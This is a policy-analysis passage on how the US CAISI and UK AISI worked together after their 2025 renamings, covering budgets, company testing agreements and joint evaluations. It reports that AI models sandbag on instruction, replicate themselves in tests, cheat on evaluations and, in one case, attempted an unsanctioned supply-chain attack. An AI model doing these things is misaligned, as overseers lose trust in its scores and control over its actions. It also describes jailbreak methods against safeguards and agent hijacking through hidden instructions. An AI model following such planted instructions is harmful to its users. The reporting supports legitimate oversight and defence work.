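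Later in 2025, CAISI was recruiting AI experts as federal employees and guest researchers to help it carry out the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It is unclear how many people it hired, and the Associated Press reported a year later that it was still tiny.

The British institute seems to have grown, though the numbers are vague. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024. At the end of 2025, Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had spent the year growing its team of researchers, engineers and policy specialists, and when he left, the institute thanked him for guiding it through "rapid growth". Both statements come from the institute itself, but its output is consistent with them. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and published its first report on trends in what frontier models can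 do. The number of models tested is not directly comparable with CAISI's 40 evaluations, because one model may go through several evaluations.

### Did anyone cross the Atlantic?

In 2024 the institutes agreed only to "explore" exchanges of staff. The wording became firmer after the renamings. In September 2025 the two governments committed to "advancing the partnership" between the UK institute and CAISI, and Transformer quoted the commitment as including "exchanging talent between the Institutes".

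Neither institute appears to have announced a staff exchange. Beaumont's review of 2025 lists ten achievements, including the institute's international work and the growth of its own team, but no secondment to or from Washington. This is only weak evidence that none took place, since governments don't always publicise secondments, especially in security work. Three months may also have been too short to arrange one. CAISI's places for guest researchers could in principle have given a British specialist a way in. But as far as the public record shows, the governments have promised staff exchanges twice without carrying one out, and the American side had no permanent head to do so for much of the following year.

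### Budgets

The figures at hand are initial budgets, so they don't show how each institute's spending changed from the year before its renaming to the year after. The British government gave the taskforce that became the UK institute an initial £100 million in 2023. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* gives the US institute's initial budget as $10 million, but it is an online reference page and a weak source for a budget figure. If both figures are roughly right, the British started with more than ten times as much money, though the two sums may not have covered the same length of time.

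By mid-2026 some members of Congress wanted to give CAISI much more money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft bill, known as GAAIA, that would have authorised $100 million for the centre. Congress usually authorises funding in one law and provides the money in a separate appropriations law, which may provide less than the authorised amount or nothing. GAAIA's sponsors had not introduced it, and its clause overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats.

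Lawmakers then tried to put an amount closer to the larger sum in another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in the last week of June. A procedural rule keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, then $20 million, so they dropped their amendments before formally introducing them. This suggests that the new name had not turned Congress against CAISI, and may even have made it easier for Republicans to support, but it does not show that CAISI received any more money.

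The UK institute's move to the Cabinet Office will make later budget comparisons harder, because its costs will presumably move to a different department's accounts. None of this shows whether either renaming led to a budget cut or increase. The safest conclusion is that both bodies had enough money to keep testing models at a steady rate, and that the American one operated on a much smaller scale than its supporters in Congress thought necessary.

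### The American company agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed their voluntary agreements with US AISI in August 2024. Nothing suggests that either company withdrew when Kelly left or when Lutnick renamed the institute. In June 2026 Gizmodo, again citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that both companies' relationships with CAISI dated back to the Biden-era institute. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. Anthropic's relationship with CAISI had by then also outlasted the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

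The terms of the company agreements changed. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said they built on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directions and the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The earlier partnerships are presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic. The revised wording does not appear to be public, so outsiders can judge the changes only from NIST's general description of what the agreements now allow.

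Government testers may examine a model before and after its release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The agreements also support testing in classified settings and let specialists from other agencies take part.

The provision for classified work goes beyond the unclassified evaluations that Lutnick assigned CAISI to lead in June 2025. It lets American testers use secret information about weapons or cyberattacks, but probably makes some of the work harder to share. British officials could still take part, because the UK is one of the closest intelligence partners of the US, but they would need the right clearances and permission for each kind of information. The two institutes could publish very little of the results.

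The UK institute may also have lost its role in the American agreements with AI companies. When NIST announced the original agreements in 2024, it said that US AISI would work closely with the UK institute on its feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. ExecutiveGov's account of the 2026 agreements mentions other American agencies and lists recent CAISI projects with a non-profit organisation and the General Services Administration, but it does not mention the UK. This does not show that the renegotiation removed the British role, since a trade publication's summary can easily leave out a foreign partner, but readers can no longer assume that the role continues.

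Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the May agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. That is a fair description of the White House's shift, but the change was smaller for CAISI, because voluntary agreements had been on Lutnick's list from the start and the centre was extending its existing work with two companies to three more.

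### The British arrangements with the same firms

The UK institute also formed partnerships over the same period. In late 2025 it began one with Google DeepMind, about half a year before that company's agreement with CAISI. Beaumont wrote that the partners would share access to data and publish jointly. The partnership's subjects include AI's effects on the economy and the monitoring of a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces before answering.

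Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere have signed broader memorandums with the British government. According to Beaumont, all of these include commitments to work with the institute. Such commitments are looser than a promise to hand over every new model before release. In practice, the institute had real access to at least two of the companies. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to attack biological safeguards and found dozens of weaknesses.

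Microsoft reached agreements with both governments' testers and announced them together in May 2026. It agreed to work with the US testers on better methods for finding unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse, including shared datasets and workflows. Its work with the UK testers would cover how to test dangerous abilities and safeguards, and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* states in its opening that Google and xAI had also agreed to give their models to both institutes, but its details concern only Microsoft, so it is doubtful whether xAI had signed anything with the UK institute.

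| Developer | US body | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement of August 2024, apparently renegotiated by May 2026 | Government memorandum with a commitment to work with the institute |
| Anthropic | Agreement of August 2024, apparently renegotiated by May 2026 | Government memorandum with a commitment to work with the institute |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Research partnership from late 2025 |
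| Microsoft | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Research agreement announced in May 2026 |
| xAI | Agreement announced in May 2026 | Mentioned by ITPro, without details |
| Cohere | Not among the announced agreements | Government memorandum with a commitment to work with the institute |

Each institute makes its own arrangements with developers, so neither depends on the other for access to models. When NIST renegotiated its agreements, the UK institute's partnerships did not change, and a British election or reorganisation would not end CAISI's right to test a model. However, the institutes can jointly test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to both sets of testers.

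The separation protects the British less than the Americans, because most of the leading developers are American companies and must obey US law. In June 2026, as Straight Arrow News reported, the Commerce Department cited national security and made Anthropic close Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, to foreign users. It is unclear whether the order applied to the UK institute, but the US government could evidently block a foreign tester without changing that tester's agreement. In autumn 2026, the White House asked developers directly to keep new models from the British.

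### The TRAINS taskforce

Specialists from other agencies can take part in CAISI's tests through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. US AISI set it up on 20 November 2024, the day after publishing its first joint report with the British, and chaired it. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members were the National Institutes of Health and three departments: Energy, with ten national laboratories; Defense, with the National Security Agency; and Homeland Security, with its cyber security agency.

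The members were to lend one another experts and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Their subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The joint reports with the British had a considerably narrower scope and did not cover nuclear or conventional weapons.

The Biden administration set up TRAINS under a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, and the taskforce survived the renaming and grew. In a note added to the 2024 announcement in May 2026, NIST wrote that TRAINS had continued to expand under CAISI and included participants from more than ten agencies. The size of the increase depends on how one counts, because the founding list mixes whole departments with agencies that belong to them. The announcement's subheading named six bodies,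 including the Commerce Department, and by that count membership had at least nearly doubled. The note does not list the new members.

This growth gave CAISI a way to make up for its small size. It has few biologists or nuclear physicists of its own, but it can borrow them from the national laboratories, and some of them can work with classified material. The growth also made the Americans less dependent on a foreign partner for expertise. Specialists from several of the founding agencies had contributed to the report on the 2024 tests of o1, which the British co-signed. By 2026 CAISI could call on a larger group of these specialists whether or not the UK institute took part, and its agreements with companies expressly allowed it to do so.

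## Did the shared agenda move to national security and standards?

Both institutes largely kept their testers and company agreements, so they could choose what to work on, and by late 2026 their publications showed what they had chosen. Their work overlapped most on cyberattacks, safeguards and measurement methods, which they had already shared in 2024. The bigger changes were outside this overlap, where CAISI began to rank Chinese models against American ones and draft guidelines for industry, while the UK institute expanded its research on loss of control and on AI's effects on users.

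Published work is an imperfect guide to either institute's agenda, because an institute may be working on subjects it has published nothing about. According to UK AISI's December 2025 post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. CAISI's agreements also allow for results to be shared confidentially, as NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in March.

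### Cyberattacks

The two bodies' published results are closest on cyber. UK AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests. Models completed half of the "apprentice" cyber tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. It also estimated that the longest tasks models could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, were doubling in length about every eight months.

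In May 2026 UK AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It had also begun to use simulations in which a model has to carry out every step of an attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations.

CAISI published its cyber results mainly in assessments of Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8, along with the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21% of the available marks, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier.

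In July 2026, the UK institute estimated that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The two institutes' estimates therefore agree fairly well. That month they also published a joint assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a third Chinese model.

### Chemical and biological misuse

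The UK institute has published far more on this subject. It wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with doctorates or equivalent experience. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models now beat the biology experts by up to 60%. In another study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet.

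By October 2026, the institute was also studying specialised biological models. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

NIST's March presentation lists chemistry and biology among the abilities that CAISI tests with other federal agencies, but CAISI appears to have published hardly any of the results. The closest published result is a section on sensitive biological questions in its assessment of GLM-5.2, which answered more of them than the American models did but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures the model's willingness to answer more than its ability to answer correctly.

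The two institutes have in a sense reversed roles since 2024, when the US institute published its biology results for the joint reports and the UK institute withheld its own. They may well exchange findings privately, but outsiders can no longer compare the institutes' results on biology as they can on cyber.

### Safeguards and hijacked agents

The UK institute has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, though some have become much harder to break. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one of two models released six months apart as to break the other. In February 2026, the institute published an automated method for finding jailbreaks that work against even the best-defended systems.

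CAISI has concentrated on a related weakness, agent hijacking. An attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked. To test for this, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. It also wrote a program that searches for strong attacks by evolving earlier ones, because a model that resists a fixed list of known attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts.

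US AISI published its first experiments on hijacking AI agents in January 2025, before either institute changed its name, and the UK institute soon worked with it on agent security. On 2 April 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a security startup that runs public contests to attack AI models, announced that US AISI had joined the UK institute's contest as a co-judge. The announcement came seven weeks after the UK institute was renamed and two months before the US institute was.

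The partners were still working on hijacking a year later. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a contest on hijacking. Its co-authors included three people from CAISI and two from the UK institute, along with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model had weaknesses.

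### Did Britain drop safety?

Kyle's letter kept risks from the models themselves within the UK institute's remit, and the institute went on to publish work on them. Less than four weeks after the renaming, it set out its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself to other computers without human help.

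UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, opens with economic growth and "serious security risks", the language ministers had used in February. It describes the institute's purpose more broadly, as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. The Trends Report, seven months later, calls the institute an organisation "dedicated to AI safety and security research".

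The Trends Report also contains results on loss of control. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models could sometimes "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in a test, when the testers told them to. The institute had no evidence at that point of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate or sandbag.

The institute also funded outside research on the problem through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems do what people intend. The project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, by which time its total funding had reached £27 million, not all of it British public money. The institute also tested several Anthropic models for misalignment, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In October 2026 it examined why Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, had attempted an unsanctioned attack on the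 software supply chain during one of the institute's tests.

CAISI has no comparable programme, but some of its work concerns the same behaviour. In December 2025 it described how AI agents cheat in tests and how it had built a tool to search its old records for examples. The UK institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. CAISI treated cheating as a measurement problem, because it inflates a model's score. Cheating can also be a small example of what alignment researchers worry about, which is a model pursuing a goal in a way that its operators did not want. The institutes can therefore work together on cheating even if only one of them describes it as a question of control.

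### Users and society

The two agendas hardly overlap on AI's effects on people. The UK institute found that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It also published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*. In April 2026 it reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model's reply is. Two months later it released a five-language test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked. Its work on crime included three scenarios of fraud and cybercrime, and measures to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

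CAISI seems to have published nothing similar. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House steered NIST away from the subject, telling it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its main guide to managing AI risks. NIST does run a programme on AI's positive and negative effects, but through its Information Technology Laboratory rather than CAISI, the British institute's usual counterpart.

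The same productivity experiments could serve both governments, though the US wants the measurements partly to speed up AI adoption. Under the plan, NIST would help measure how much AI increases productivity on realistic tasks, and the UK institute has already run a pilot study of common office work.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The largest addition to the American agenda was the assessment of foreign AI, which both Lutnick's list and the AI Action Plan called for. CAISI published its first such assessment on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. The assessment covered cost, security, political content and popularity as well as ability.

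According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were 12 times as likely as those based on American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar results, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini.

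Lutnick said the results showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without built-in refusals, replied in an angry essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling the evaluation a "political hit piece". He argued that CAISI had found no backdoors or data theft, had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's Chinese servers and running its models on one's own computer, and had relied on private tests that nobody else could repeat. He also complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models or tested American models for American bias.

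Some of Hartford's criticism is wrong. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight. He also described the cost comparison as a price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge), but CAISI had compared the cost of reaching similar results. He was right, though, that a test that counts only one government's political narratives is not a general test of bias. The press release also gave several results only as ratios, which makes it harder to decide whether to use the model. "Four times as many" could mean 4% compared with 1%, or 80% compared with 20%.

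CAISI's next assessment, published in December 2025, was more restrained. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The model scored 40% on one cyber benchmark, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and well below GPT-5's 73.5%. On one of the two mathematics tests it scored 93.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

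This time CAISI gave absolute figures for political content. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% when asked in English. A month after its release, people had downloaded it a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 over the same period, so its influence abroad was limited at that point.

#### How far behind?

The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 turned the comparison into a single number. CAISI adapted a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models. If model *i* has ability θ<sub>i</sub> and task *j* has difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, the probability that the model solves the task is

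p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields. A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every 200 extra points of ability roughly triple its odds of solving the task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, scored about 800, which put it about level with GPT-5, then eight months old. GPT-5.5 scored about 1,260, so its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

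In DeepSeek's own tests, its model matched American ones that were only two months old. Both results may be honest, because the estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and they included tasks that were unlikely to be in DeepSeek's training data. This is a good answer to Hartford's objection to private tests, although outsiders still can't check the results. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out errors in its set-up. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a finding it would probably have left out if its only aim were to discredit Chinese models.

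The July assessment of GLM-5.2 also had mixed results. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the model, but it did not refuse any of the ten tasks to develop cyberattacks. Neither of these 2026 assessments has a section on Communist Party narratives, which makes them closer to British testing.

The UK institute has tested some of the same models, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones to see how soon anyone can download dangerous abilities, whichever country the model comes from. The Trends Report expressly avoids ranking particular developers. Both approaches can use the same data because the best open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese.

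### Standards and shared tools

CAISI's work on standards is mostly about how to test models and secure agents. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines meant to make test results valid, transparent and easier to reproduce. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduced a companion publication on the statistics of benchmark results. The UK institute had released HiBayES, its own statistical method for the same kind of problem, in May 2025.

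CAISI started its work on agents by collecting evidence. In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST asked industry, academics and security specialists how to develop and deploy agents securely. The questions covered threats specific to agents and ways of limiting what an agent can access. The request drew about 400 responses. It became part of a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative, which also deals with whether agents from different companies can work together, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In March 2026 NIST said it would publish guidelines on agent security, and others to help developers prevent "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, so the distillation guidelines serve industrial competition as well as security.

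The UK institute has had more influence through software than through formal guidelines. In 2024 it released Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models. CAISI, the American body whose tasks include securing US dominance of international AI standards, has used Inspect for some of its most political tests. It used Inspect's built-in agent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro and rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect for the GLM-5.2 assessment.

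The institutes also write together about methods. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK institute and other evaluators, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). An agent working on a long task leaves a record too long for people to read in full, so evaluators use "scanners", programs that search it for particular patterns. One scanner looks for refusals, and another for signs that the model suspects it is in a test. A third finds commands that failed because a tool was missing, which would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. The paper's case studies use Inspect Scout, a British tool that CAISI helped shape by suggesting features it needed.

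### The network drops "safety"

The group through which the two institutes worked with other countries also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The members confirmed the new name after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became the network's coordinator.

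The public record does not appear to show who pressed for the new name. The US is the most likely candidate, since Lutnick had already removed "safety" from the US institute's name and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. The British had dropped the word from their own institute's name earlier, so they had little reason to resist. But they still used it with other partners, as in a June 2026 joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security".

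American influence on the network's technical work is better documented. In February 2026 the network published a list of key practices and open questions. CAISI (2026) said the emerging consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including the draft of NIST AI 800-2, and promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network. UK AISI emphasised the open questions, such as how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

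The network (NAAIMES) published its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It explains how to decide what to measure, choose existing benchmarks, get the best performance out of a model, and find faults in the test.

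Its advice on comparisons addresses a problem from the network's 2024 pilot, in which three institutes got different scores for the same model. Evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they may need different prompts for different models if they want to find out the most each can do. They should also check a sample of automated grades against human judgement.

The document mainly covers tests in which a model answers questions and software grades the answers. It leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. This excludes most of the American and British institutes' harder work, including much of their work on cyberattacks, hijacking and alignment. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will give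 particular attention to agents next. For now, the network's agreed guidance is about measurement in general, which all ten members can accept without agreeing on which dangers matter most.

### What the partners still share

The two institutes were already working together on national security and measurement before they were renamed in 2025. Their 2024 memorandum and joint reports together covered cyber, biology, safeguards and common methods, which account for most of the overlap in their work. Of the subjects both now publish on, only the testing of Chinese models clearly follows from the new mandates.

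| Subject | UK institute | CAISI | Overlap in published work | Shared before 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Long-term trends, simulated attacks, open-weight models | Mainly within assessments of Chinese models | Strong | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Scientific knowledge, lab protocols, studies with novices | Willingness to answer sensitive biology questions | Weak | Yes, for biology |
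| Safeguards and agent security | Jailbreaks, contests, automated attacks | Jailbreaks, hijacking tests, contests | Strong | Jailbreaks yes; joint work on agent security from 2025 |
| Loss of control and alignment | Self-replication, sabotage, monitoring, research grants | Cheating in tests | Slight | Partly, through tests of software and AI development |
| Users and society | Persuasion, emotional support, fraud, child sexual abuse | Barriers to adoption | Almost none | No |
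| Chinese models | Tested mainly as open-weight models | Ability, cost, security, political content, popularity | Partial, mostly cyber | No |
| Measurement and standards | Testing software, statistical methods, coordination of the network | Guidelines, agent standards, statistical methods | Strong | Yes |

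## What have the institutes tested together since the renamings?

The two institutes still share work on cyberattacks, safeguards and measurement, but they have rarely published test results jointly. Since February 2025 they appear to have published one joint evaluation of a model, in July 2026, of a Chinese model that was already available to the public. They have tested American models in parallel, and the companies that made them have published most of the details. The international network's testing exercises have gone ahead without the US.

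| Date | Work | UK institute | American institute | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2025 | Gray Swan's contest on attacking AI agents | Co-judge | Co-judge | Joint support for an outside test |
| May to August 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Biological safeguards of both | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Parallel |
| Up to September 2025 | Anthropic's safeguards, including those on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Attacks on the safeguards | Attacks on the safeguards | Parallel |
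| July 2025 | The network's agent-testing exercise | Leader of the cyber half | Not among the participants | Multilateral |
| July 2026 | Cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Co-author | Co-author | Joint |

### The network's test of AI agents

The network published its third testing exercise on 17 July 2025, to coincide with a meeting of its members in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. It does not list the US, although the Australian Department of Industry says the US was represented at the meeting.

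The American institute had been renamed six weeks earlier, but its absence began before that. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's pilot in November 2024, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) records. By the second exercise, Japan had replaced the US among the leaders and the US was no longer listed as a participant, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network published that exercise on 10 February 2025, four days before the British renaming. The teams must have done much of the work in the weeks before, so the Americans may have stayed out while Biden was still president. The published accounts give no reason for the absence.

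Singapore led the half of the third exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the teams took tasks from public datasets and rewrote some of them, turning questions about how to do something into instructions to do it. They gave the agent simulated tools, which behaved like real ones but could not send money or messages to anyone. Two other AI models, and then human annotators, judged the full record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answer.

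In some of the tasks, the user had bad intentions. In others, the user wanted something harmless, but a file or tool result contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest were harmless but risky, such as posting a set of messages, one of which contained a password. The pass rate was the share of tasks on which the human annotators judged that the agent had behaved safely. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and it could fail one of the risky tasks because it couldn't use its tools. The pass rate therefore measures competence as well as safety, and it can make an agent that uses tools badly look more dangerous than it is.

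The pass rate in English was about 40%. The best rate in any of the nine languages was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested only conversation. UK AISI took this as a sign that models are harder to keep safe when they act than when they only converse, but cautioned that the two exercises had used different models and topics. The judge models' ratings differed from the human annotators' on 23% and 28% of tasks, and were more lenient in most languages. This matters for every institute because evaluators would like to use software instead of paying people to read long records, which is slow and expensive.

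The UK institute led the other half, on cyberattacks, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the AI Office's part. The teams gave two open models ten attempts at each task in two public benchmarks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied settings such as the token limit, the prompt, the tools and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is.

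Some of these choices mattered for only one of the models. Raising the temperature, for example, made one less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes. The models also ran into faults in the virtual computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. UK AISI recommended trying out settings on a few tasks before the full test, setting the token limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping, and checking that every task can be solved. It added that more capable models might make better use of a higher limit, which became important a year later when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3.

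### Two kinds of testing at OpenAI

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the institutes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the US institute tested ordinary product security, while the UK institute tested biological safeguards.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and computer systems on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access, which helped them understand how the system was built, and the team attacked the released version in July. They found two previously unknown flaws. CAISI first thought other protections would stop an attacker from using these flaws, but the team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past those protections about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer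 systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The British work was longer and went deeper into the company's systems. From May 2025, the UK institute looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many different harmful requests, in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it:

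- prototypes of safeguards that the public had not seen;
- versions of the models with some of the guardrails removed;
- the company's internal rules on biological misuse;
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the option of switching off individual protections during a test.

The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining the classifiers that flag harmful content. Some weaknesses in the product's setup let harmful material in or out without alerting the moderation system. OpenAI gives no repair times for these, so the one-day fix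 for ChatGPT Agent can't be taken as typical of the whole programme.

The UK institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, who also had inside information that real attackers would lack. The number of weaknesses found is therefore a poor guide to how easily a criminal could have discovered them, but better evidence of how much a government tester can find when a company cooperates.

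### The same safeguards at Anthropic

Both institutes have tried to get past Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), each institute evaluated several versions of the system on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August, so the work continued through the renaming of the US institute in June.

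Anthropic gave the testers models with every level of protection, from none to full. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past each layer of defence in turn. They also saw the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded. The company also shared documents about its safeguards' design and their known weaknesses.

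The testers got past early versions of the safeguards with misleading instructions, with coded requests, and by splitting harmful text into pieces that each looked harmless. They also built software that improved weak attacks automatically. Anthropic patched the weakness to misleading instructions and improved its detection of coded requests. It redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using the most recent automated attack to improve its defences. It gives no dates for any of the repairs.

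Anthropic credits most of the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute they came from, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two teams' findings overlapped. If the teams mostly found the same weaknesses, there may not be many left to find, but if they found few of the same ones, a third team would probably have found more.

The institutes said little about the results. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post of 13 September, referred readers to the companies' accounts and said the work underscored "the value of UK-US partnership on AI security". In a similar note on 25 September, CAISI (2025) said it had completed the evaluations "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute" and that the two bodies were still working on measurement, standards and the abilities of the most advanced models. This was the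 firmest American statement about the partnership since Lutnick left it off his list of tasks in June.

"Partnership" could mean that the two teams exchanged attacks every week, or only that they told each other what they were doing. Without a common report, their work at both companies counts as parallel testing, and how much they coordinated is unknown. The accounts also come from companies describing weaknesses they had mostly fixed. OpenAI was fairly candid in admitting that an attack on a released product worked half the time, but neither company published a success rate for attacks on the repaired safeguards.

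### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

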